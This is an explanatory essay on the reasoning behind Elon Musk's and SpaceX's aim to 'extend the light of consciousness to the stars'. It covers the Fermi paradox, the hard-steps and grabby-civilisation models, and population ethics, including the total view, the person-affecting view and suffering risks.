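# Extending the Light of Consciousness: How a Case for Space Settlement Meets Longtermism and AI

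## What "extending the light of consciousness" means

The "light of consciousness" is Elon Musk's phrase for conscious life, which he pictures as a small flame that could go out. Musk thinks that humans may be the only conscious creatures in the universe, that a disaster on Earth could wipe them out, and that people should therefore settle other planets. SpaceX, the rocket company he founded in 2002, has made the idea part of its official purpose. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its first public share sale, lists three aims: to make life multiplanetary, to find out what the universe is really like, and to "extend the light of consciousness to the stars".

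Making life multiplanetary is an engineering project to settle people permanently on a second planet. Understanding the universe is a scientific ambition, which SpaceX connects with its work on AI. Extending the light of consciousness is a claim about what matters. It treats awareness, the capacity to experience anything at all, as the thing most worth carrying to other stars, but doesn't specify whose awareness. The prospectus's seven-page glossary has no entry for consciousness, though it has entries for "booster catch", "Kardashev Type II" and "watt".

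Musk is SpaceX's chief executive and runs the electric-car maker Tesla. SpaceX launches rockets and operates Starlink, a satellite internet service. Musk founded the AI company xAI in 2023, and SpaceX bought it in February 2026. xAI makes the Grok family of AI models.

The version of the prospectus that circulated in May 2026 already included the mission statement. Ervine (2026), in *Proposed SpaceX IPO Makes ‘Moonshot’ Literal*, noted that it recurs in the risk factors, where a company warns investors what might go wrong. SpaceX priced its shares at $135 each on 11 June (*Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering*, 2026).

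### From life to consciousness

Consciousness was a late addition to Musk's case for Mars. In a 2007 interview for the PBS programme *Wired Science* (transcribed by The Singju Post), he called making life multi-planetary the "holy grail" but did not mention consciousness or extinction. The interviewer asked whether people had damaged the Earth so badly that a new civilisation elsewhere was their only hope. Musk said that he didn't think so at all and was optimistic about humanity on Earth. He wanted to go to Mars because he thought a spacefaring future would be "far more exciting", and richer in human experience, than a future on one planet.

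In June 2008 Musk gave The Henry Ford, an American museum, a more philosophical reason. He proposed judging an event's importance against the whole history of life. On that scale, he thought, perhaps ten events would stand out, among them single-celled life, the move from sea to land, and consciousness. The spread of life to a second planet would belong on the same list. He called consciousness a "necessary precursor" to that spread because he thought no species could cross hundreds of millions of miles of hostile space without it. But he wanted to spread life itself, and said SpaceX hoped to make a difference in the "extension of life beyond Earth".

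Three years later, Musk emphasized people. In a 2011 radio interview that Marketplace (2016) recalled, he said the country should aim for a "self-sustaining human civilization on Mars" and compared the step to the evolution of multicellular life. In a 2012 speech at Caltech, which Peter Fisk reproduces, he said he had worried about the purpose of things and had found an answer in advancing knowledge and expanding "the scope and scale of consciousness". Survival became prominent at about the same time. Musk Wiki's *TED2013* quotes him contrasting a humanity out among the stars with one confined to Earth "until some eventual extinction event".

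Both ideas appear together in "Exodus", Ross Andersen's long interview with Musk for the magazine Aeon. The Lowy Institute's *Elon Musk's mission to Mars* (2014) dates the essay to about the start of October 2014 and notes that it made news for Musk's estimate that a self-sustaining Mars colony would need a million people. In the extract that Gizmodo reprinted, Musk imagines a world that has solved poverty and disease but has no humans left to enjoy it. He complains about people who regard humanity as a blight on the planet, and responds, "I think we have a duty to maintain the light of consciousness". He was using the phrase by the autumn of 2014 and may have used it earlier.

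Musk kept giving the older reason. In 2015 he offered two main reasons for settling Mars, and Stranger's Guide quotes the one he called "defensive", keeping the light of consciousness from going out. In a 2019 interview with Jeffrey Kluger of Time magazine, which CBS News published as *Extended transcript*, he gave a similar pair, saying that an exciting future requires spacefaring and that a species on several planets would probably keep the light shining for longer.

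### The window, and the money

Musk made his fullest statement of the argument in September 2019, at the end of a presentation in Texas in front of a prototype of Starship, the large reusable rocket he intends for Mars. Inverse's *Elon Musk calls on the public to "preserve human consciousness" with Starship* gives his reasoning. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and in several hundred million years the expanding Sun will make it too hot for life. If evolution had taken ten percent longer to produce conscious beings, or some 450 million more years, they would never have appeared. Musk concluded that consciousness is "a very rare and precious thing". He added that a window for it to leave the Earth has opened only now, and "might not stay open for long".

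The Sun's deadline is hundreds of millions of years away, so humanity could wait a few centuries and lose almost nothing. The urgency has to come from a nearer danger that would end the ability to build such rockets. Musk did not name one in this passage, though in the interview with Kluger he spoke of "self-annihilation or some external event". In a later post quoted by Inverse, he wrote that it is "extremely uncertain" how much time remains.

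In 2021 Musk began to use the phrase in arguments about his wealth. After Senator Bernie Sanders called the fortunes of Musk and Jeff Bezos immoral and unsustainable, a writer at the website Clean Technica defended Musk. Musk replied to the article in March that he was "accumulating resources to help make life multiplanetary" and to extend the light of consciousness to the stars, Complex reported. In the socialist magazine Jacobin, *We Don’t Need Elon Musk to Explore the Solar System* (2021) accepted the goal of settling space but opposed relying on private wealth to fund it, arguing that the work would take many generations and that only the public sector could do it. In October, when Senate Democrats proposed a tax on billionaires' unrealised gains, Musk tweeted that he planned to use his money to reach Mars and "preserve the light of consciousness", according to Fortune (2021).

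In *Elon Musk*, an article on the tax plan, Brown wrote that Musk had long been using the line, but that the more one hears it "the more it becomes a slogan". According to the article, Musk told the New York Times in 2018 that he wanted capital to help humanity become a multi-planet species. So he was citing Mars to explain his wealth well before the dispute over the tax, though without mentioning the light of consciousness.

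Musk extended the idea to machines in 2022, when he said on a podcast that people should have more children and "probably have digital consciousness, too", since more thinking meant more consciousness (Fortune, 2024). According to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Wants to Turn AI Into a Cosmic Religion*, he has also claimed that AI's survival depends on spreading consciousness and populating the galaxy.

By 2026 AI had a large place in SpaceX's official case for settling space. Under the heading "Why This Matters Now", the company begins with the risk of extinction. It says human civilisation has only ever lived on Earth, where it faces threats that nobody can predict or control. Settling other worlds would provide "species-level redundancy", so that the light of consciousness would no longer depend on one planet and humans would be spared the fate of the dinosaurs. SpaceX then says the rapid emergence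 of AI "intensifies the urgency of our mission", because data centres need power faster than grids on Earth can add it. American generation was roughly flat for fifteen years and grew by less than three percent a year between 2023 and 2025. Solar panels in space can produce more than five times as much energy for their area as panels on the ground. SpaceX therefore wants orbital compute, meaning AI data centres on solar-powered satellites. In the long run it hopes for Kardashev Type II status, in which a civilisation uses the full energy output of its star.

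In 2019, Musk argued for settling space now because he worried that the chance to leave Earth might pass. SpaceX now adds that AI can speed the journey and needs the power that space can supply. In this passage, the company names resource depletion and instability on Earth as harms from AI, but it does not list AI among the threats that could end humanity.

In an August 2026 speech to staff, in which he also called on them to win at AI, Musk said that SpaceX had set out with the clear purpose of making life multiplanetary, carrying consciousness beyond Earth and understanding the universe. 瓦砾村夫 (2026) published a Chinese translation of the speech in *马斯克最新SpaceX讲话全文*. Musk's 2007 and 2008 interviews support his claim about making life multiplanetary, but he did not call spreading consciousness a purpose of the company in either one.

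### The argument in steps

Put in order, Musk's statements and SpaceX's make the following argument. The 2019 speech comes nearest to containing all of it.

1. Conscious life is rare, and Earth may be the only place that has it.
2. Conscious life is valuable, so its disappearance would be an immense loss.
3. Conscious life is fragile for as long as it lives on a single planet.
4. The chance to spread it to other planets may be brief.
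5. So spreading it comes first, ahead of most other things that people could do with the same money and effort.

Nobody can yet check whether conscious life is rare, and Musk presents the claim as a working assumption. In January 2024 he told the commentator Ben Shapiro that people should assume the "tiny candle of consciousness" is alone until they have firm evidence otherwise, Fortune reported. He used the candle image again at Davos in January 2026, according to Rev's *Musk Speaks at WEF*. The assumption matters because if there are minds on many planets, human extinction would still be a catastrophe for humans, but consciousness would continue elsewhere.

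Rarity doesn't make something valuable, since a disease can be rare too. Musk tends to mention rarity and value together, but getting from "there is very little consciousness" to "there ought to be more" requires a further argument about what conscious beings add to the world and whether a great many of them would be better than a few.

The claim about fragility is an argument for keeping a backup. Fortune (2026) notes that Musk has described Mars as an insurance policy for humanity. A backup has to keep working after the original fails, so he wants a self-sustaining city rather than an outpost that depends on shipments from Earth. Such a city would protect only against disasters confined to one planet, such as an asteroid strike, and not against a weapon or hostile machine that could follow people to Mars.

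Musk says he is unsure how long humanity will be able to settle space. In 2019 he called himself an optimist and spoke only of "some chance" that the window would close soon. That may be enough for his argument, since even a modest probability of an immense loss could justify a large effort now.

Saying that settlement "comes first" is stronger than some of what Musk has said. In 2008 he asked for "a small amount of our resources" and granted that problems on Earth mattered too. In 2019 Kluger suggested to him that the same energy might do more good if he spent it on climate change. Musk replied that his full attention might bring Tesla's contribution forward by a couple of years, and that he would accept that delay in order to have SpaceX as well. This is an argument for doing both, but putting settlement ahead of nearly everything else requires a view about how much the distant future counts.

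### The moral vocabulary

*Longtermism* is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time; strong versions hold that it is the top one. A longtermist might, for example, pay for defences against a plague that could end civilisation before paying to treat today's patients, because far more people may live in the future than are alive now. Deccan Herald connects this reasoning with Musk's companies and adds that some longtermists also count nonhuman beings that can feel. Musk has praised two philosophers close to the view, Nick Bostrom and William MacAskill.

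An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of the good the future could hold. An asteroid that killed everyone would be an existential catastrophe, and so would a permanent worldwide tyranny. People disagree about whether such risks are a good reason to go to Mars. The Economist called Musk's fear misplaced and argued that making Earth expendable is a poor motive for settling other planets. *The goodness of being multi-planetary*, a post on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, asked whether Musk or the magazine was mistaken.

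Two further terms concern people who do not yet exist. On the *total view*, a world is better the more well-being it contains, so adding happy lives improves it. A Mars city of a million people who enjoyed their lives would make the world better even if nobody on Earth benefited. On the *person-affecting view*, choices matter because of how they affect particular people, taken here to be those already alive, and not because of how many people come to exist. The same city would then be worth building only for its benefits to people living today, such as settlers or customers for cheaper rockets.

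Musk has spoken of maintaining and preserving the light of consciousness, and also of extending and expanding it. Expansion fits the total view easily. Both views support preservation insofar as they count the death of everyone alive as terrible, but a Mars city would not rescue the billions of people on Earth from such a disaster. It would ensure that somebody was left. The "redundancy" that SpaceX promises is for the species, so valuing it highly requires caring about people who will be born after the catastrophe, or about the continuation of conscious life for its own sake.

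## Is Earth the only place with conscious life?

At Davos in January 2026, Musk gave two reasons for thinking that humans may be alone. He said that nobody knows of life anywhere else, and joked that SpaceX has 9,000 Starlink satellites in orbit and "not once have we had to maneuver around an alien spaceship", according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. He then said that "we need to assume" that life and consciousness are extremely rare, and that "it might only be us".

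The satellites circle a few hundred kilometres above the ground, so their clear path is no evidence about life around other stars. It is better evidence that no one has found life elsewhere, but people have searched very little of the sky. Musk isn't certain. Later in the same conversation he asked whether there are aliens, answered "Maybe there are", and said that travellers to other stars might find many long-dead civilisations.

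His assumption makes more sense as a precaution than as a conclusion from evidence. People who wrongly assume that they are alone will guard conscious life more carefully than they need to, but if they wrongly assume that they have neighbours, they may let the only conscious life die out. Precautions take resources, though, and Musk asks for "everything possible". How much people should do depends partly on how likely it is that there is no conscious life elsewhere.

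### The Fermi paradox and the Drake equation

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues at Los Alamos where everybody was. The universe is vast and old, yet we see no sign of other civilisations, a puzzle now called the *Fermi paradox*. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) estimates that a technological species would need between 1 million and 100 million years to spread through the galaxy. The galaxy's disk is about 10 billion years old, so a species that started early could have settled all of it many times over.

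In a 2023 post, Musk called the absence of any aliens the "scariest answer" to the puzzle, as Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Elon Musk makes the case for why his $2.2 trillion tech empire*. A year earlier, he had commissioned a sculpture of a giant fork in the road to represent the "Great Filter", a hypothetical barrier that stops nearly all life from becoming a spacefaring civilisation.

Most attempts to say how many civilisations there should be use the Drake equation, which estimates the number N that we could detect in the Milky Way:

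N = R × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

R is the number of stars that form each year. The next two factors are the fraction of stars with planets and the number of habitable planets around each such star. The three after that are the fraction of habitable planets where life starts, the fraction of planets with life where it becomes intelligent, and the fraction of intelligent species that we could detect. L is the number of years a detectable civilisation lasts.

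Astronomers know the first two factors fairly well. Nobody has a good estimate of how often life starts, because Earth is the only known case and we could not have found ourselves on a planet where it failed to start. Published values of N range from 0.0003 to 100 million, and 64 percent of them are above 100.

### Why multiplying best guesses misleads

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that the paradox comes largely from using a single best guess for each factor. For example, suppose a galaxy has 10,000 suitable planets, and the chance that a civilisation arises on each one is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. The average chance is about 1 in 200, which gives 50 expected civilisations. If 1 in 200 were the true chance, the probability of an empty galaxy would be only about 2 in 10 billion trillion. But 1 in 200 is not one of the possibilities.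 If the true chance is 1 in a million, the galaxy is empty 99 percent of the time, so the overall chance of an empty galaxy is close to one half.

Sandberg and colleagues give an example that multiplies nine factors, each between 0 and 0.2, to estimate the number of civilisations per star. Using the best guess of 0.1 for every factor gives one civilisation per billion stars. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have 100 civilisations on average, and the chance of it having none would be 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. When they instead drew each factor at random from its range, the galaxy was empty 21.45 percent of the time. The average was still 100, because a minority of very crowded galaxies offset the many in which a few low factors made civilisations so rare that none arose.

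They then applied the method to the real equation in two ways. First, they sampled published values for each factor and recombined them, which gave a 30 percent chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 10 percent chance that we are alone in the observable universe. Second, they used their own judgement of what science has established. For the rate at which life starts, they chose a distribution with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude, centred on a rather generous one origin of life per habitable planet. This gave a mean of 27 million civilisations in the galaxy but a median of 0.32. The chance that we are alone was 52 percent for the galaxy and 38 percent for the observable universe.

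These figures don't account for the fact that we have seen no sign of anyone else. Sandberg and colleagues used Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, to factor in several versions of that observation, one at a time.

| Observation added | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% |
| No civilisation at any of 1,000 stars studied | 53% | 39% |
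| No civilisation within about 59 light years | 57% | 42% |
| No galaxy-wide civilisation in a survey of other galaxies | 66% | 54% |
| No civilisation has settled our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

Silence from nearby stars is only weak evidence that Earth has the only conscious life, since almost every theory predicts that silence. The absence of alien settlers is much stronger evidence, but only if civilisations that can settle the galaxy usually do. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* disputes that assumption. If exponential growth is unsustainable for any intelligent species, others could exist without having reached us.

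Sandberg and colleagues state that their result does not show that we are alone. It reflects our ignorance, mostly about how life begins. For now, their work supports Musk's claim that we "might" be alone much better than his argument from satellites does.

On these numbers, our failure to detect other civilisations mostly raises the probability that life rarely starts. It is only very weak evidence about how long civilisations last, so it gives little support to the inference that they reliably destroy themselves and that ours will probably do the same. Sandberg and colleagues add that this could change if scientists narrowed the uncertainty about the early steps to less than seven orders of magnitude. Anyone arguing that danger to our civilisation makes a second planet urgent needs evidence of that danger from somewhere other than the Fermi paradox.

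### Neighbours too far away to see

In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) ask why humans appeared so soon, and their answer suggests a more crowded universe. They begin with the *hard-steps model*, which the physicist Brandon Carter introduced in 1983. A hard step is a stage that life must pass through to become intelligent, but that would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. The origin of life and the first complex cells may both be hard steps. The chance of completing n hard steps is proportional to the available time raised to the power n. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long has 64 times the chance.

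About 95 percent of stars will outlast the Sun, some lasting two thousand times as long. If their planets can support life, nearly all civilisations should arise in the distant future, which would make our own appearance 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang surprisingly early.

Hanson and colleagues explain this with a deadline. They suppose that some civilisations are "grabby", meaning that they expand fast, last indefinitely, visibly change the regions they occupy and keep new civilisations like ours from appearing there. Such civilisations would eventually fill the universe, so a species that sees no sign of them must have evolved before then, no matter how long stars keep burning.

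The model has three unknowns, each estimated from something we can observe. The date of our own appearance indicates roughly when grabby civilisations arise. The number of hard steps in Earth's history, with six as a middle value, determines how steeply the odds of one arising increase with time. The speed of expansion is estimated from the fact that we see no grabby civilisations. If they expanded slowly, we would probably see their regions as huge patches in the sky. If they expand at more than half the speed of light, they arrive soon after their light does, so they are visible from few places they have not yet occupied.

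On these estimates, grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe's volume. Roughly one arises per million galaxies, and our descendants could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. Even so, we are probably alone in the Milky Way. Civilisations that never expand would have to outnumber grabby ones by more than ten thousand to one for even one other civilisation to have ever existed in our galaxy.

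Both papers make it plausible that we are alone in the galaxy, but they disagree about what lies beyond it. The grabby model depends on the assumptions that the date of humanity's appearance is a typical sample and that expansion is visible. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) questions the second assumption. If machines expand without much waste light or heat, an ordinary-looking sky is weaker evidence that nobody is expanding. Hanson and colleagues accept part of this point, acknowledging that we cannot use the empty sky to estimate the speed of expansion if the changes are too subtle for us to have noticed.

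### Were the hard steps hard?

Musk's 2019 argument, that conscious beings must be rare because they appeared with so little time to spare, is a simple form of Carter's. Carter had noticed that humans took about 5 billion years to appear, roughly half the Sun's lifetime. He saw no reason for the pace of evolution to match the lifetime of a star. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, we should have appeared much earlier. If it usually takes far longer than a star lasts, it will appear on only a few planets, and will tend to appear late on those. Carter preferred the second explanation. In his later *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), he noted that hard steps would make intelligent life very rare even where primitive life starts easily and conditions are good.

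In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (published in Science Advances in 2025), Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) offer another explanation for why humans appeared so late, which is that the Earth could not have supported us much earlier. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, people need at least 53 to 59 percent of today's oxygen level. The atmosphere reached that level reliably only about 400 million years ago, so it has suited humans for roughly the last nine percent of the planet's history. Complex cells and animals also could not evolve until oxygen rose, though they needed much less. On this account, evolution moved about as fast as the environment allowed, and the fact that humans evolved not long before the Sun makes Earth uninhabitable does not imply a series of unlikely events.

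Supporters of hard steps point out that some innovations seem to have happened only once, which suggests that they were very improbable. Mills and colleagues answer that the first success may prevent a second, because the newcomers fill the niche or alter the environment in which they arose. Other successes may have died out without leaving a trace. The ancestors of plants and algae gained the ability to photosynthesise by absorbing a bacterium more than a billion years ago. Biologists long thought this event was unique, until they recognised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done something similar about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If they had lived and died out in the Precambrian, fossil hunters would almost certainly never have realised that the event happened twice.

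Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted Carter. The rise of oxygen could itself have been a fluke, in which case there would be hard steps in geology instead of biology. They propose to settle the question with telescopes, since most Earth-like planets of sufficient age should have oxygen-rich air if no step was hard. Until someone looks, the closeness that impressed Musk has at least two good explanations, and only one of them implies that we are rare. The dispute also affects the grabby model, because with few or no hard steps, humans look less early and there is much less reason to infer that distant expanding civilisations exist.

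All three papers are about technological species, whereas Musk talks about consciousness. Mills and colleagues describe tool use in crows and octopuses. The last ancestor that octopuses shared with mammals was probably a tiny, unintelligent worm, so if octopuses have experiences, consciousness may have evolved more than once on Earth alone. A galaxy without other civilisations could still contain many conscious animals. But those animals would not build rockets, so humans would still be the only species able to take consciousness to other stars.

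### What other civilisations would change

On the total view, most of what humanity could lose by dying out lies in space. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* argues that futures with space settlement would contain so many more beings than futures on Earth that they account for nearly all the expected value or disvalue. This reasoning treats all of space as lost if humans die out. But if others would settle the same galaxies, much of what humanity lost would go to them instead.

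The philosopher Derek Parfit thought a war that kills everyone would be far worse than one that kills 99 percent of people, because it would also destroy humanity's future. *Parfit + Singer + Aliens = ?* points out that the difference is smaller if aliens would realise that future's value anyway. Both wars would then be terrible mainly because of the people they killed.

In *Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources*, Riché (2025) used earlier models of how common spacefaring civilisations are to estimate that other civilisations would eventually take 84 percent of the resources humanity would have used, or 64 percent on a more conservative model. The figures depend on a disputed question about how to make decisions. *Causal decision theory* counts only what an action causes, while *evidential decision theory* also counts what the action indicates about others, such as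 exact copies of us in a very large universe, who will presumably choose as we do. Counting these copies gives more weight to universes in which civilisations are common, which produces the 84 percent estimate.

Riché found the claim mostly incorrect under causal decision theory. Our choices make the most difference in a universe where nobody else would use what we leave behind, so someone who cares about total consequences should give that possibility extra weight. This is a more careful argument for Musk's rule that we should assume we are alone. It requires only a reasonable chance that we are alone and the view that the amount of value at stake matters.

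How much value would be lost if we went extinct also depends on what other civilisations would do with the resources. On the 84 percent figure, if they produced as much value from each star as we would, our extinction would lose 16 percent of the long-run value that our descendants could have created. The loss would be 58 percent if they produced half as much, 100 percent if they produced none, and greater still if they filled their worlds with suffering. Riché suspects that the values of different civilisations are similar on average, because we know so little about how human ancestry would shape a civilisation millions of years from now. People alive today can influence what their descendants do but not what aliens do, which is a good reason to work on improving humanity's future but doesn't show that our future is already better than theirs.

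Replacements might also come from Earth. The planet should stay habitable for another one or two billion years, and Riché suggests that a new intelligent species could evolve here after us. Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen doubted this in *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, a written debate that Tremlett (2025) hosted. He found it reasonably plausible that evolution seldom produces cultures that accumulate technology over generations, in which case nothing similar would follow us. MacAskill put the chance at perhaps 1 to 5 percent that humans die out this century and no technological species ever replaces them.

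### Alone, rare or unknown

If humans are alone in the region they could ever reach, and nothing like them would evolve again, their extinction would mean that no one ever settles it. Musk describes this case, and it is where a backup is worth most, whether or not being alone also makes humans more significant in themselves.

If civilisations are merely rare, one in another galaxy could replace us here only if it travels. Hanson's grabby civilisations, which expand through space, would replace us, but only after hundreds of millions of years. Rarity can also be a different reason to expand, since people who expect neighbours with bad values might want to occupy territory before those neighbours do.

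The evidence does not settle whether Earth is the only place with conscious life, but that uncertainty is enough for most of Musk's purposes. Suppose there is a 39 percent chance that we are alone in the observable universe, the low end of the range Sandberg and colleagues give after taking into account that we have detected no aliens. Suppose also, contrary to Musk's view, that if we are not alone, aliens would take our place and do just as well. The expected long-run loss from human extinction would still be 39 percent of what it would be if we were certainly alone, so an astronomically large loss would remain astronomically large.

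The uncertainty does more to weaken the claim that settlement comes first. Although other civilisations could make up for our absence, they could not correct what our descendants do with the places they settle. If extinction would remove only 16 percent of the future's value, ensuring that humanity survives to reach the stars becomes less important relative to improving how it behaves there. Riché would therefore give preventing nuclear war and engineered plagues a lower priority relative to work on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. The same reasoning would lower the priority of a city on Mars built as a backup.

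## Why spreading consciousness is thought to be good

Even if Earth has the only conscious beings, we need a further reason to think there should be more of them. Musk's phrase combines three separate reasons. Musk usually says that more consciousness would help us understand the universe. On the total view, more good lives make a better world. And the Oxford philosopher Guy Kahane argues that if nothing else in the universe has value, then what happens to us matters enormously. A person could accept any one of these reasons and reject the other two, and the three favour quite different futures.

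### A philosophy of curiosity

Musk traces his reason for wanting to spread consciousness to his teens, when he wondered whether life was pointless. He read religious texts and German philosophy, and in remarks quoted by Catholic World Report he advises teenagers against reading Schopenhauer and Nietzsche. Douglas Adams's comic novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* helped him more. In it, a computer spends 7.5 million years calculating that the answer to life, the universe and everything is 42, which is useless because nobody knew the question. According to Business Insider's *A Young Elon Musk Discovered A Critical Business Insight*, Musk concluded that the question is often harder than the answer, and that people who understood the universe better would know better what to ask.

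In Ashlee Vance's 2015 biography, Musk says we should "increase the scope and scale of human consciousness" to learn what questions to ask. He called this his "driving philosophy" at the TED conference in April 2022 (Business Insider, 2022). In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he left out the word "human" and spoke of "digital and biological" consciousness.

This reasoning is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to already know the meaning of life. If people don't yet know what is worth doing, it makes sense to keep alive the beings who might find out. Adams's plot supports Musk up to a point. The computer designs a greater one, the Earth, to find the question. Living things are among its parts, and aliens demolish it five minutes before it finishes. New Humanist's *Elon Musk claims to be inspired by The Hitchhiker's Guide* argues that Musk missed another of the book's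 lessons, that people find ultimate answers by living their lives and not by asking each other or machines.

Musk goes quickly from valuing curiosity to wanting more people. Mollman (2024), in *Elon Musk says his religion is ‘one of curiosity’*, quotes him telling Ben Shapiro that expanding consciousness means increasing the number of conscious beings, and "therefore, we need more humans. Pretty simple." More people will probably make more discoveries, an idea that Jeff Bezos also relies on when he wishes for a trillion people. But the relationship isn't that simple, because someone has to make a discovery only once for everybody to use it, and schools, instruments and time matter too. A billion extra people without schools would add a great deal of consciousness but contribute very little to physics. A modest population that lasted a million years might learn more than an enormous one that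 lasted a century.

Curiosity is a reason to want capable, inquisitive minds and to keep them going for a long time. If a machine could do science without being aware of anything, satisfying it might not require consciousness. A discovery is still worth having if it comes a thousand years late, so the only reason to hurry is the danger that inquiry might stop.

Curiosity doesn't require happy minds either, and Musk seems to accept this. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, he discusses *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a society that keeps itself content with a drug. Musk asks whether people really want constant peace and happiness, warning that the result might be "essentially sterile and ossified", and wonders whether anyone could appreciate life's highs without its lows.

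### More people on Earth

Musk was campaigning for higher birth rates before he tied them to curiosity in the Shapiro interview. At a Wall Street Journal event in December 2021, he called the falling birth rate "one of the biggest risks to civilization" and predicted that civilisation would crumble if people did not have more children (Hou, 2021). He repeated the warning to Fox News in 2025, according to NewsNation's *Musk says ‘civilization will disappear’ unless birth rates change*. These warnings are about preventing a collapse, so a person could share them without any interest in the nature of the universe. Wanting more minds for the sake of knowledge is a separate reason, which would apply even if the population were growing.

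Musk's population figures are poor. New Statesman (2024) checked his claims that the world's population would fall to a tenth of its size within three generations, and that the birth rate was perhaps half of what is needed to replace each generation. Forecasters expect the population to rise to ten billion, and the global birth rate is still above replacement. His first claim roughly follows from his second, since halving a generation three times leaves an eighth, but the second is wrong for the world as a whole.

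### Adding good lives

Supporters of the total view want more minds because of the wellbeing those minds would have. Joseph Gottlieb's *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?* (2023) repeats an estimate by philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill. If humanity has a 1 percent chance of lasting the roughly one billion years that Earth should stay habitable, with ten billion people in each century, the expected number of future people is 10¹⁵, or a million billion, not counting anyone who might live in space.

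On the total view, there should be as many minds as can have lives worth living. They need not be human, since animals' lives can also go well or badly, and suffering counts against the total. Delay is bad because resources that could support good lives go unused in the meantime, and Nick Bostrom has calculated how large that loss might be. A galaxy of contented people who never asked a question would be a great success on this view, though it would fail by Musk's standard.

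The best-known objection is the *repugnant conclusion*. If only total well-being counts, a big enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one with wonderful lives. Gottlieb replies that our intuitions about huge populations may be unreliable, and that every rival theory also has consequences that are hard to accept. For example, if we average well-being instead of adding it up, creating a few miserable people can be better than creating many people whose lives are good but below average. Philosophers have proved that no theory can satisfy all of a short list of attractive conditions.

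The person-affecting view is a deeper challenge, because its supporters deny that an empty galaxy is a loss to anyone. Jan Narveson's slogan for it is that morality is about making people happy, not making happy people. As John Broome explains the reasoning, if it were better for a woman to live than never to have lived, then never living would have been worse for her. But if she had never lived, there would have been nobody for it to be worse for, and so nobody wronged.

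Gottlieb's best reply compares two outcomes. In the first, ten people have severe nausea. In the second, ten different people exist and only five of them have it. The second outcome seems better, yet nobody in it is better off than they would have been in the first, so harm to a particular person cannot be all that matters. But both groups have ten people, so the example doesn't show that adding happy people is an improvement. Someone could care about the suffering of whoever comes to exist and still see no reason to create more people.

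Gottlieb finds a moderate version more plausible, in which creating a happy person has some value but less than helping someone already alive. This version still supports most of the total view's conclusion. If each of the 10¹⁵ future lives counted for only a thousandth as much as a present one, together they would count for as much as a trillion present lives. People who give new lives no weight can still reject the astronomical numbers.

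### Being the only thing that matters

Kahane (2013), in *Our Cosmic Insignificance*, argues that the vast size of the universe does not make humans unimportant, though people commonly feel that it does. A pain would be just as bad in an infinite universe as in a tiny one. But importance, unlike value, depends on what else deserves attention. A patient on a crowded ward has to compete with the other patients for attention, while someone crying out alone in a huge hall does not.

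The argument is that we have value because our suffering and our lives matter. If we are alone, then we and the animals around us are the only things in the universe that have value. Kahane objects to the idea that a canyon has value even if nobody sees it. He points out that there are probably trillions of canyons on other planets, so their combined beauty might then outweigh everything that happens to living creatures, which he finds absurd.

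Kahane also thinks that rarity adds to the value of something valuable, as it does for the remains of an antique statue. This is an odd reason to spread consciousness, because minds become less rare as they multiply. A statue's rarity is a reason to stop people from smashing it, but not to make copies, except as insurance.

Kahane's argument therefore requires only enough minds to keep consciousness going, and a small, lasting population might be enough. These minds need not be human. In an otherwise unconscious universe, he writes, "even a glimmer of snail-like sentience would be precious", though he thinks most people would agree that human intelligence has a special value. He finds a "cosmic urgency" in surviving and averting disaster, which supports a backup on Mars much better than it supports filling the galaxy. Our importance also extends to the harm we do. Kahane says that if we are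 alone and "create hell on Earth", we make the universe itself bad.

### Is consciousness good in itself?

Musk speaks as though any increase in consciousness would be good, but hardly anyone would think that creating a mind in constant agony improved the world.

Gottlieb calls a creature conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature. He argues that only conscious creatures can be better or worse off, so nothing can be better or worse for a rock. Kahane quotes the philosopher W. D. Ross, who thought that nothing in a universe without minds could be good in itself. Nothing in such a universe would be painful or tragic either. Consciousness makes both good and bad lives possible, so the value of adding more of it depends on what the added lives are like.

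Someone might still hold that experience always has a little value, even when pain outweighs that value. This would defend the claim that consciousness is good in itself, but it would not justify increasing consciousness without regard to how the new minds feel.

Gottlieb borrows a thought experiment from the researcher David Althaus to show how much people can disagree about how much happiness would outweigh extreme suffering. Althaus asks how many happy inhabitants a utopia would need before you would create it, if everyone in it were kind, intelligent and free of involuntary suffering except for 100 people in extreme agony. People who answer with a few thousand will probably welcome a large future if they expect it to go fairly well. Those who answer that no number is enough will find a future in space frightening, even if nearly everyone in it is happy.

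### Suffering among the stars

The philosopher Émile Torres made the best-known version of this objection in a 2018 paper for the journal *Futures*. Torres expects settlers on different worlds to become strangers as evolution and technology change their bodies and minds and their cultures diverge. Some might doubt that the others are conscious, and so feel no duty to spare them pain. In a summary for *Nautilus*, Torres describes how mistrust could then lead to war. One society builds defences, its neighbour mistakes them for preparations to attack and arms itself, and both become more dangerous even if neither wanted to fight.

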